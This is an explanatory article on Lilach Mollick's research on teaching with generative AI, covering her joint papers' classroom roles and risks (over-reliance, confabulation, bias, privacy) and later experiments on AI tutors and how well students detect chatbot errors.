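# Lilach Mollick on over-reliance, AI errors and student responsibility in AI-assisted learning

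## Lilach Mollick's work and the classroom risks she names

Lilach Mollick is an education researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. She designs ways to teach with generative AI and has published them in a series of papers since December 2022, most of them written with Ethan Mollick, an associate professor at Wharton who studies innovation and entrepreneurship. The papers give teachers ready-made exercises in which students work with an AI. In them, she also warns that students may let the AI do the thinking they would have learned from, believe its errors, which it can present with complete confidence, or miss its biases. She and Ethan Mollick still want teachers to assign AI, and to hold students responsible for what they do with it.

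The exercises run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that learn from vast amounts of text and write a reply to whatever a user types. A prompt is the text the user gives the model, and a detailed one can make the model act as a tutor, a critic or a student. A hallucination, which the Mollicks also call a confabulation, is a false statement that the model presents as fact.

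### From teaching games to AI

Mollick holds a doctorate in education and a Master of Science in professional writing from New York University, according to *Lilach Mollick*, a Wharton Interactive staff profile from her time as the group's Director of Pedagogy. Wharton Interactive made teaching games that let students rehearse things that are hard to practise in real life, such as pitching to an investor or negotiating. In *AI Agents and Education*, Mollick, Mollick and colleagues (2024) report that the team had spent ten years making simulations, which students had played more than 100,000 times. They write that a single simulation needed game designers, programmers, subject experts and fiction writers, and often took months or years.

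In a 2024 podcast interview with Sarlin and Kornell, *AI Hype and Reality in Education with Ethan and Lilach Mollick*, Lilach Mollick recalled the team's discovery that one ChatGPT prompt could do 60 to 65 percent of what they had been building by hand. This was an estimate of the design work saved, and she gave no figure for how much students learned from the result.

She later co-founded Wharton's Generative AI Labs and was co-director at the time of the interview. The Labs' *About Us* page now lists her as co-founder and Senior Research Fellow, and Ethan Mollick as Faculty Director.

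### The joint papers

*New Modes of Learning Enabled by AI Chatbots* (Mollick and Mollick, 2022), the first paper, appeared on 12 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT, when many educators were worrying about cheating and unreliable answers. It uses that unreliability as teaching material. In one assignment students ask the chatbot to illustrate a concept in three different scenes, then rank the scenes by how correctly each applies it. In another they coach the chatbot through successive drafts of an essay and are warned not to assume that confident answers are correct. In a third they fix a list of steps, such as the steps to a PhD. All three assignments depend on students already knowing something about the topic, a condition that recurs in the later papers.

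*Using AI to Implement Effective Teaching Strategies in Classrooms* (Mollick and Mollick, March 2023) describes how teachers can use AI for five techniques that work but take more time than most teachers have: giving many varied examples, explaining an idea in several ways, setting frequent low-stakes tests, finding out what a class has not understood, and spreading practice over time. The AI drafts the material and the teacher vets it before any student sees it. Mollick and Mollick insist on this vetting because a subtly wrong example can teach the wrong lesson.

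In the third paper, *Assigning AI*, Mollick and Mollick (2023) have students work with the model directly, which largely removes that filter. A teacher can try out the exercise beforehand but cannot know what output each student will get, so much of the checking falls to the student. Mollick and Mollick released the paper in June 2023 and revised it that September. It has nearly 59,000 downloads on SSRN, an online repository.

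By April 2024, Mollick and Mollick were asking teachers to build their own exercises. *Instructors as Innovators* (Mollick and Mollick, 2024) supplies prompts for simulations, critique, co-writing and tutoring, along with "blueprints", which are prompts that help teachers write other prompts. It tells teachers to test each exercise before using it, including by checking what happens when a student won't cooperate or just asks for the answer. It also explicitly warns that students might depend on the AI to do their work, which could lead to "learning loss".

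Two months later, the Mollicks and four colleagues released their paper on simulations. It describes PitchQuest, a prototype in which separate copies of GPT-4 play a mentor, an investor and an evaluator while a student practises a business pitch. The mentor is instructed not to write the pitch for the student. Mollick and her colleagues report that the AI could lose track of a story, show bias or turn a character into a caricature, and that it handled pitching and negotiation well but had trouble with difficult conversations, conflict and ethical dilemmas.

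### Seven roles for AI

*Assigning AI* sorts classroom uses into seven roles and attaches a benefit and a risk to each.

| Role | What the AI does | Risk the authors attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | Gives feedback on a student's work | The student accepts feedback that may contain errors |
| Tutor | Explains a topic and asks questions about it | Uneven knowledge and a serious danger of confabulation |
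| Coach | Prompts a student to reflect or to plan ahead | Incorrect advice, or a tone that does not suit the student |
| Teammate | Offers a team other viewpoints, for example as devil's advocate | Errors, and "personality" conflicts with the team |
| Student | Receives explanations, so that the real student learns by teaching | Confabulation or arguing that derails the exercise |
| Simulator | Sets up situations in which to practise a skill | An unsuitable degree of realism |
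| Tool | Helps a student get more done in the same time | The student outsources thinking as well as work |

Wrong information appears in five of the seven rows. Handing over one's thinking appears only in the last row, and the June 2023 version covers that role in less than a page, without the separate sections on risks and student instructions that the other six have. It is odd to give this role so little space, since many students presumably open a chatbot to get a task done.

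### Four classroom risks

Mollick and Mollick name four risks that apply to classroom use in general, apart from the risks of each role. The first is confabulation, in which the model includes invented but plausible facts in an otherwise useful answer. This happens most often when it is asked for quotations, sources or other detailed information. They rate the danger highest when the AI is the tutor and lowest when it plays the student. The second risk is bias, which can come from the text a model trains on or from later training by people meant to limit its output. The bias may concern gender, race, a viewpoint, an approach or a political affiliation.

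They describe two kinds of instructional risk. A persuasive model may teach material that is not part of the course and so undercut the teacher. The second risk is over-reliance. They see "a substantial risk that students will use AI as a crutch", which would undermine the learning the exercise was meant to produce. They give this warning about their own prompts, which they wrote to improve learning.

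The remaining risk is privacy. Companies may use whatever a student types to train future models. ChatGPT had a privacy mode that promised not to do this, but in 2023 the authors found the privacy policies of many other models unclear, and often the law as well. They ask teachers to follow local rules, to keep students from entering data that could put their privacy at risk, and to let students opt out of AI assignments. Across the roles, they repeat a simpler rule for students, which is to share only what they are comfortable sharing.

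The exercises themselves, however, encourage students to disclose information. The coach asks a student to describe a challenge that the team did not overcome. The teammate asks for a list of everyone on the project and their skills, so one student's answer discloses information about others. In the 2024 paper, Mollick and Mollick observe that the simulation may become more personal as a student tells the AI more, giving the example of a student who mentions being in medical school. Much of the exercises' appeal is that they adapt to the individual, which they can do only if the individual discloses something. A rule about comfort leaves each student alone to weigh personalization against privacy, probably without knowing what the company does with the data.

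*Assigning AI* leaves out the long-term risks of AI development and the ethics of how companies train the models, but it advises instructors to consider both before bringing AI into a classroom. The 2024 paper covers part of the ethics of training, with brief warnings about copyright and about the low-wage workers on whom some of the training depends. Its discussion of ethics also omits long-term risk.

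Mollick and Mollick describe their seven uses of AI as "still in their infancy and largely untested" and expect teachers to find out by trial and error what works. In April 2024 they were still calling their exercises demonstrations and "not a final, tested solution", and asking for rigorous research. Older work on how people learn supports the designs. The case for the AI tutor, for instance, rests on studies of human tutoring, in which students gain because the tutor makes them explain and generate answers. Those studies make the exercises worth trying, but they don't show whether students will put in the same effort for a machine.

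### What she says in her own voice

In the podcast interview, Mollick told Sarlin and Kornell that a raw model, one with no instructions from a teacher, can play roles only superficially. If it is set up as a tutor, "it's going to not do a great job". It may hallucinate or do fine, she said, but its explanation will not suit the particular student, take account of what the student already knows, or push the student to help construct the knowledge. This criticism would apply even to a model that made no factual errors.

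Her remedy is for teachers to write what they know into the prompt, including where students usually go wrong on a topic and what counts as evidence of understanding. With that information, the AI behaves "more like a good teacher", though she added that it is not as good as one. She also thinks teachers have a head start in writing prompts because they are used to breaking a task into steps for someone new to it.

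Ben Kornell, one of the hosts, asked whether institutions facing large costs had reason to wait for better technology. "I don't think that anyone should wait," Mollick said. She expected the models to improve, but they come with no instruction manual, so people have to spend hours trying them on the tasks they do to find where their own expertise still beats the AI's. They should then share what failed as well as what worked. Her argument is good for teachers, who can recognise a bad answer in their own field, but it applies less easily to students, who are still acquiring the expertise they would need to judge the AI.

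In that conversation, it was Ethan Mollick, not Lilach, who talked about bias and people losing skills to AI. He predicted "deskilling" unless people pay attention to it, and he acknowledged that the models have bias problems. Lilach's name is on papers that contain both warnings, which is good evidence that she was willing to endorse them. But those papers use "we" throughout, so they are poor evidence of who thought of each idea. The order of names doesn't help, since Ethan comes before Lilach alphabetically. Crediting her with the teaching design because of her training, and him with the rest, would be a guess. Individual contributions are even harder to identify in PitchQuest, which has six authors.

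Her 2025 publication, also co-written, deals more with model reliability than with teaching. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 100 times in each of four wordings. Under the strictest standard, which required all 100 answers to be correct, GPT-4o did only 5 percentage points better than random guessing, a difference that was not statistically significant. When only a majority had to be correct, its score rose by nearly 18 points. Replacing "please" with "I order you" made little difference overall, but on single questions it changed GPT-4o's success rate by as much as 60 points, up on some and down on others.

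The questions were hard and neither model was the most advanced available at the time, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The inconsistency matters more to a teacher than the scores. If one student gets a correct answer from a prompt, a classmate who uses the same prompt may not. The Mollicks had already told teachers in 2024 that they could not guarantee any prompt would work at a given time.

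## Students letting AI do their thinking

Students learn mostly through effort, such as recalling a fact without looking it up, explaining an idea in their own words, or rewriting a draft that doesn't work. This effort matters more than the essay or solved problem they hand in. Teachers could treat the finished work as evidence of effort when it was hard to produce without it, but now a chatbot can produce the work for the student. In *Assigning AI*, Mollick and Mollick warn that because AI can write, summarize, outline and draw conclusions so quickly, students may not learn to do these things themselves. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of empirical studies, makes a similar point about AI that lets students bypass the struggle through which they acquire a skill. This can happen even when the AI is right, since a student can copy a correct answer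 and learn nothing from it.

The Mollicks call this risk "outsourcing thinking, rather than work". They don't define the two terms, and the difference depends on what the assignment is for. Summarizing an article is routine work that a doctoral student can safely give to AI, but it is exactly what a fourteen-year-old has to do to learn to find the main point of a text. A list of permitted AI uses therefore can't separate thinking from work unless the teacher also decides what students should be practising.

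By 2024 Mollick and Mollick had largely dropped the distinction, and when they warned of learning loss, they wrote only of AI doing students' work. Learning loss could mean that students forget what they knew or fail to learn something new. The experiments mostly measure failure to learn, by comparing students who had AI with students who didn't.

### How the tutor prompt makes students work

The Mollicks address this by instructing the AI to leave the thinking to the student. Their tutor prompt has the AI ask what the student wants to learn, at what level, and what they already know. It must ask one question at a time and wait for each reply, so the session stays a dialogue. The tutor then explains the topic in small pieces, with examples suited to the student, and offers hints and leading questions instead of solutions. It tries to end its messages with a question so the student has to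 keep producing ideas.

The 2023 prompt bans "immediate answers". In 2024, Mollick and Mollick also told the tutor not to give the answer when a student asks for it. The session ends only when the student shows understanding by explaining the concept in their own words, connecting an example to it, or applying it to a new problem.

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20 percent and later cuts it by 20 percent, and a student has to work out for homework whether the price is back where it began. A student who pastes the question into a plain chatbot learns at once that the price ends up 4 percent lower, because 1.2 times 0.8 is 0.96. The chatbot's reply includes "Does that make sense?", the student types yes, and the homework is correct. But the student may have concluded that a rise and an equal cut always lower the price by 4 percent, when changes of 30 percent lower it by 9 percent.

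The instructed tutor would start by asking what the student knows about percentages. If the student thinks the two changes cancel out, the tutor suggests trying them on a $100 jacket. The student gets to $120, works out that 20 percent of 120 is 24, and arrives at $96. The tutor asks why the second change was bigger than the first. Once the student explains that it was 20 percent of a larger number, the tutor asks the student to predict what would happen with 30 percent. This takes several minutes, while the chatbot took seconds, but the student does the arithmetic and the explaining.

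The Mollicks forbid the question that the plain chatbot ended with. They noticed that Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Advanced tended to ask students "Do you follow?" or "Do you understand?", even when the prompt warned that students might be unable to judge. GPT-4 was more likely to test the student's understanding. The Mollicks therefore wrote a rule that teachers could add to the prompt, which bans such questions and tells the tutor to keep the student explaining and giving examples. The rule includes their reason: "The student doesn't know enough to know if they understand".

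This is a good rule, but they don't follow it consistently in their materials. The 2023 instructions advise students to tell the tutor which parts they understand and which they don't, and to report afterwards any gaps they noticed in their knowledge. Both tasks require self-knowledge, and the rule is based on the assumption that students lack it.

The models didn't follow the prompts consistently either. Of the five chatbots that Mollick and Mollick listed in June 2023, only GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing could run the tutor prompt, and Bing sometimes failed to ask one question at a time. In a related 2024 exercise, in which students have to find the connection between two concepts, they warned that the AI might give the connection away while trying to help.

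### The tool role has no such protection

The Mollicks locate this risk in students' use of AI as a tool, and the tutor prompt does not help with that use. In their one paragraph on it in June 2023, they call it "in many ways the most exciting use of AI", mention software, poetry and simulated interviews, and encourage teachers to experiment and share prompts. They provide no prompt of their own and no advice on which parts of a task students should do themselves.

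Mollick and Mollick explain that these uses are too specific to individual classes, which is a fair reason for not writing a standard prompt. They could still have given a general rule, such as asking students to attempt the task before they turn to the AI. In the abstract of the September 2023 revision, they added that the paper includes prompts for each of the seven approaches. Even a good prompt would have limited value here, because people use a tool to get the task done, and a tool that withholds the answer has failed in a way that a tutor has not. The assignment itself therefore has to keep students from letting AI do their thinking.

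### The experiment in Turkey

At a large Turkish high school, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared a plain chatbot with one instructed to act as a tutor. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, was published in PNAS in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn term of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics.

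Each session began with a teacher reviewing a topic. Students then practised on their own and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. One group had notes and a textbook. A second had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Its prompt also contained the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that teachers expected students to make.

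| Practice condition | Estimated practice score | Estimated exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The GPT Base group did 48 percent better during practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on the exam. The GPT Tutor group did 127 percent better during practice, and its exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of students without AI.

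The students misjudged how using AI had affected them. Bastani and colleagues report that students in the GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less or done worse, while those in the GPT Tutor group believed they had done significantly better on the exam. A tutor that asked these students whether they understood would have received misleading answers.

The message students most often sent GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Students might therefore have done badly because they learned wrong methods from the chatbot. To check, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it made many errors with problems on which it made few. Its reasoning errors greatly reduced practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic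 errors had a small effect, for which the evidence was weak. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch.

That conclusion is plausible, though less certain than the exam result. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the exam loss was estimated at 3.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Models have become much better at school mathematics since then, so their errors should mislead fewer students, but students also have more reason to copy their answers.

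The experiment supports the Mollicks' warning more strongly than their remedy. GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, which the Mollicks' general tutor prompt lacks, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers and how much from accurate feedback.

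### Later trials

A smaller trial in a course on mathematical proof found a similar gap between assisted and unassisted work. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) compared 75 students who had early access to AI support with 78 who got it later. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On a midterm without AI, the early-access students scored about 2.5 points lower than the others after adjustment for an earlier exam, but this difference was not statistically significant.

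But ordinary AI doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gain was still there a week later, though essay quality changed little.

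Contractor and Reyes caution that students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so the later result is better evidence. They also found that AI access raised test scores but not students' own assessment of what they knew. The Turkish students had overestimated their learning, while these students failed to notice a gain, so self-assessment was unreliable in both experiments.

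In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor throughout did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first, which counts against the view that students should always struggle before they get help.

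The difference from the results in Turkey may be due to the tasks. Students trying to understand a text have reason to ask for explanations, whereas the Turkish students had a sheet of problems whose answers they could copy. If so, teachers should worry most about over-reliance when a chatbot can do the whole exercise.

A much larger university trial had the most alarming results, which are also the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which instructors would add an AI assistant to their course sites. When they compared sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities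 by 0.90. Across all the courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical evidence. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15 percent of students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. He argues that so little use could hardly produce such large effects. If those 15 percent accounted for the whole fall in grades, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to send an average student to the bottom 1 percent of the class. Introducing the assistant may have changed students' behaviour in some other way, perhaps by making them more willing to use outside chatbots. But with only 30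 instructors, ordinary differences between teachers could also explain much of the gap.

The trial did not test the Mollicks' remedy, whatever caused the fall in grades. The assistant had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but it answered directly by default, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues classified about 74 percent of requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 percent as seeking feedback on the student's own work. A safeguard that teachers have to switch on may protect very few students. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

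The best evidence in the Mollicks' favour comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). In 55 science and mathematics classes with 7,200 students, instructors designed their own uses of AI. The researchers gave them technical support and a place to share what they learned, and found that this approach improved learning. It resembles the Mollicks' 2024 proposal that teachers build their own AI exercises. Because the instructors built many different things, the result supports giving teachers control more than it supports any particular tutor prompt.

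Some useful designs don't depend on withholding answers. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a system that chose each student's next practice problem. The system raised scores on a certification exam by 0.15 standard deviations.

### Students who leave the tutor

A student who finds the instructed tutor tedious can paste the same problem into an ordinary chatbot. The Turkish experiment can't show how often this would happen, because a teacher and a staff member in every room kept students off other sites. Those students also couldn't see the tutor's instructions. In the Mollicks' 2023 version, students may paste the prompt in themselves, so they can read it and delete any line they dislike. The Mollicks also tell students that they are in charge and can direct the tutor to move on. Teachers can test how a prompt responds to a student who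 demands the answer, but they can't use that test to learn what students do after they leave the tutor.

Ordinary chatbots attract this kind of use. FutureEd's *From the Field* cites an Anthropic report that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. Students who have an AI tutor may barely use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Nearly all the students tried it, but the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts; a tutor can't make students write the explanations it asks for. The learning gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

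Building the tutor into assigned work may help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested mathematics practice in which students aimed for three correct answers in a row. That requirement alone did not improve later learning. Results were most encouraging when the AI was part of the routine, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had already practised.

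Teachers in Arizona assigned problems through another AI tutor, Goblins, and half of the 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two a week. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that these students later did better in mathematics than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. They may have done better because they were more motivated. Only 6 percent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

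Grading can also encourage students to copy answers. In Turkey, many students asked GPT Base for answers even though the exam counted towards their final grades. But the practice problems also counted, so copied answers earned marks. Ungraded practice would remove that reward, and with it one reason to leave the tutor for a chatbot that simply gives answers, though a bored student might still leave.

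Mollick and Mollick suggest moving some AI tutoring outside class and using the time saved for discussion, questions and group work. They also ask students to hand in their conversations with the AI, but a student could produce a respectable transcript after getting the answer elsewhere. Faking an explanation in class is harder, with the laptop closed and a teacher asking follow-up questions.

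## Confident errors, bias and how students are told to check

A student can do all the thinking a tutor asks for and still learn something false. An LLM writes true and false sentences the same way, by predicting which words are likely to come next, so grammar, tone and apparent confidence don't help a reader tell them apart. A person who doesn't know an answer often hesitates, but a chatbot with little information on a topic can still write a polished paragraph about it.

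Some errors are easy to spot. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines AI feedback on statistics exams. In a question about who owned dogs or cats, the feedback mentioned birds and fish, which would puzzle a student but not mislead them. Eight other pieces of feedback confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (low, medium, high), with a purely nominal one, whose categories have none (blood types). A student would notice this error only if they already understood the distinction.

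### Where the Mollicks expected errors

Citations are among the details the Mollicks warned about in 2023. A citation follows a fixed pattern of names, date and title, so a model can easily produce a convincing one for an article that doesn't exist.

Mollick and Mollick ranked the risk highest for the AI tutor and lowest for the AI student. In between, they called it moderate for the teammate, which is mostly there to start a debate, and manageable for the mentor if students treat its feedback as one opinion among several. They gave no general reason for this ranking, but it fits what students know and do in each role. Students go to a tutor for knowledge they lack, and they take its explanation as the lesson. When the AI plays the student, the real student has already studied the topic and is looking for mistakes.

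### Checking a claim about learning styles

In 2024 Mollick and Mollick gave an example from their own field. When asked how best to learn, an AI may recommend "learning styles", the myth that people learn better when teaching matches a preferred style, such as visual or auditory. They attributed such errors to the many misconceptions in the online text that models train on.

Suppose a student revising for a biology exam tells a chatbot that she is a visual learner, and it gives her a plan that uses only diagrams. If she follows the Mollicks' instructions, she asks why diagrams suit her and what the evidence is. The chatbot cites a study, and she looks it up to check that it exists and see what it measured. To support the claim, it would have to be an experiment in which people who prefer pictures learn more from pictures and people who prefer words learn more from words. A survey in which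 students said they liked pictures wouldn't be enough. A good psychology textbook will explain that researchers have not found convincing evidence of this pattern. She can keep the diagrams, but she has no reason to avoid written practice.

This check works, but it is hard for her to do. She has to doubt a plan that matches what she believes about herself, and then open a psychology textbook while revising biology. A web search might return more pages that repeat the myth. A second chatbot, trained on much of the same text, might repeat it too.

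### What the teacher tests

Mollick and Mollick tell teachers to test a tutor prompt before students use it, running it several times on the exact topic they plan to teach, since a model may explain one subject well and another poorly. The teacher then asks the tutor outright for the answer and makes typical student mistakes to see how it responds. If it keeps getting things wrong, the Mollicks suggest not using it for that topic. Their 2024 paper adds some fixes to try first, such as giving the AI accurate information about a topic before asking it for an analogy.

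These tests will catch frequent errors and miss many occasional ones. If a tutor makes a certain mistake in one session out of 20, a teacher who runs five trials has a 77 percent chance of never seeing it. In a class of 30, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one student will encounter it.

The models in the first Prompting Science Report gave inconsistent answers even though Meincke and colleagues had set the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, to zero. When the researchers removed a formatting instruction to imitate how people normally ask questions, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points, while the share it got right most of the time barely changed. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer is therefore a reasonable guard against random errors, but it would not help with questions about learning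 styles, because the most common answer may be the myth itself.

The fourth report in the series, which Mollick wrote with five co-authors, tested whether telling an AI that it is an expert reduces errors, as teachers might hope. The tests used six models and about 500 very difficult questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Telling a model to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Some models given the wrong expertise declined to answer, in some cases more than 10 times out of 25.

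The Mollicks' instructions for writing a tutor prompt begin with giving the AI a role, "a friendly, helpful tutor". This can be worth doing because a role changes the tone and style of a reply, but teachers shouldn't expect it to make the reply more accurate.

### What the student checks

The Mollicks tell students to check every piece of advice against what they already know, and to ask the AI to explain anything that seems doubtful. If students are still unsure, the Mollicks tell them to consult class texts or another trusted source. They also tell students to look up every citation before trusting it and to fact-check their final work.

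Asking the AI to explain itself is the weakest of these checks, because the explanation comes from the same model as the error. Except for citations and final work, students consult a source only when they doubt a claim, so a false statement that fits what they already believe goes unchecked. It would be safer for students to look up certain kinds of claim, such as definitions and figures, whether or not they doubt them.

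### Critique exercises

The Mollicks also use AI errors as practice material. In a critique exercise, students who have studied a concept judge how well the AI applies it. One of the 2024 prompts is about groupthink, in which a team's desire for agreement leads to irrational decisions. The student chooses a setting, such as a committee planning a product launch, and the AI writes a scene with dialogue. Under the prompt, the AI must not define groupthink or explain how the scene shows it, which is the student's job. The student can then tell the AI how to rewrite the scene. If the committee agrees on a sound plan after hearing every objection, for example, the student should point out that agreement alone isn't groupthink.

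The exercise is useful even when the AI makes no mistakes, because the student still has to explain why the scene is right. Omissions are probably harder to find than false statements. In the Mollicks' 2023 example, the AI's account of distributed practice was more or less correct but left out one aspect, which a student would notice only if they remembered the whole concept.

As models improve, teachers who want students to encounter errors may have to plant them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that plants errors while students design their own chatbots. A separate model grades each student's instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade is low, the system rewrites the chatbot's reply to be materially wrong but still fluent. Students can't turn this off, and the interface doesn't reveal it. The false replies stop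 once the instructions are good enough. The tool ensures that students encounter errors, but it might also teach them that a well-written prompt produces true answers, which the Prompting Science Reports don't support.

### Can novices spot the errors?

Mollick and Mollick concede that students may not know enough to assess the AI's output, and may not feel confident enough to push back if it disagrees with them. They say this about the AI student, a role they consider the safest because students have already had instruction and practice. The problem must be worse with the AI tutor, whose students may be new to the topic.

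In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Tiffany Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners notice factual errors. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed specific mistakes into its answers. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from Li's university, gives the main figures. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and search engines, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, they had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

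Some participants saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew, which is the weakness in the Mollicks' order of checks. Performance dropped more among women and among participants who knew less about statistics. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Li suggests saving chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics. This would protect beginners, but teachers could no longer use an AI tutor to introduce a topic.

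Misleading AI explanations can lower students' accuracy more than correct ones raise it. In *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, Solan (2026) reports on a randomized trial in which 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Students with no explanation got 21 percent right, those with correct AI explanations 23 percent, and those with misleading ones 9 percent. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount. The researchers had made every misleading explanation plausible and entirely wrong, so the trial shows how badly AI can mislead novices but not how often an ordinary chatbot would do so.

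*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a participant who solved a game theory problem correctly, then switched to a wrong answer the AI had suggested.

Constant errors may be less harmful than occasional ones. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve maths problems with AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback at all. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none, though they were also more confused and spent longer on the task. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time made no statistically significant gain. The tests before and after the task used the same questions, so the gains may not extend to new problems. Learners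 with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, which supports the Mollicks' view that students need to know the topic first.

### A lesson on hallucination

Teachers can also teach students about hallucination directly. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Grace Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students who took a 2.5-hour lesson on it during a summer course in June 2025. The lesson covered why models produce false statements and how to check them. Before and after the lesson, the students answered factual questions about current events and found ten links to support one side of a debate. The researchers recorded what students did in a custom chat window and used their written reflections to learn what they did outside it.

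| Result | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Answered every current-events question correctly | 10 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Submitted at least one source that did not exist | 7 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Could describe why models invent citations | 3 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

All 19 students had agreed beforehand that LLMs can be wrong, yet many accepted the chatbot's answers unchecked. After the lesson, all but one either checked their current-events answers or used a better source, such as a web search. They improved much less at checking citations, although nearly all of them now understood the problem. Three of the four who still submitted non-existent sources had taken precautions with the current-events questions.

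Grace Li and colleagues think effort explains much of the difference. A student can type a factual question into a search engine as easily as into a chatbot, but opening ten links is tedious. Students had also learned which of their current-events answers were wrong, but nobody had told them about their broken links. One student who had switched to Google wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me." The study was small and had no comparison group, and students answered four current-events questions before the lesson but only two after it. It measured behaviour immediately after the lesson, so the improvement may not have lasted.

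The chatbot's wording also affected how often students checked its answers. Before the lesson, they checked 3 of 16 answers that the chatbot stated outright, but 6 of 10 that mentioned a limitation or recommended another source. A permanent warning may work less well. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) expresses doubt about one course assistant's notice that its responses might be incorrect.

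In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Tiffany Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning that appears with every answer doesn't help students identify which ones to check. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more.

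### What happens as errors become rarer

Current models make far fewer mistakes than those of 2023, but they still make them on difficult material, and their error rate depends on the subject, the question and whether they can search the web. HealthDay's *AI Gets a D When Judging Scientific Medical Claims* reports a study in which ChatGPT judged whether more than 700 claims were true or false. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When asked an identical question ten times, it sometimes answered "true" five times and "false" five times. These claims required a judgment about all the earlier research, so the figure doesn't apply to an algebra lesson.

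Better models probably protect novices more than better checking does. Suppose students catch 15 percent of errors, as in the statistics experiment. If 20 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, students miss errors in 17 percent of all its answers. Teaching students to catch twice as many errors lowers this to 14 percent. A model that is wrong 1 percent of the time lowers it to less than 1 percent, even if students check no better than before.

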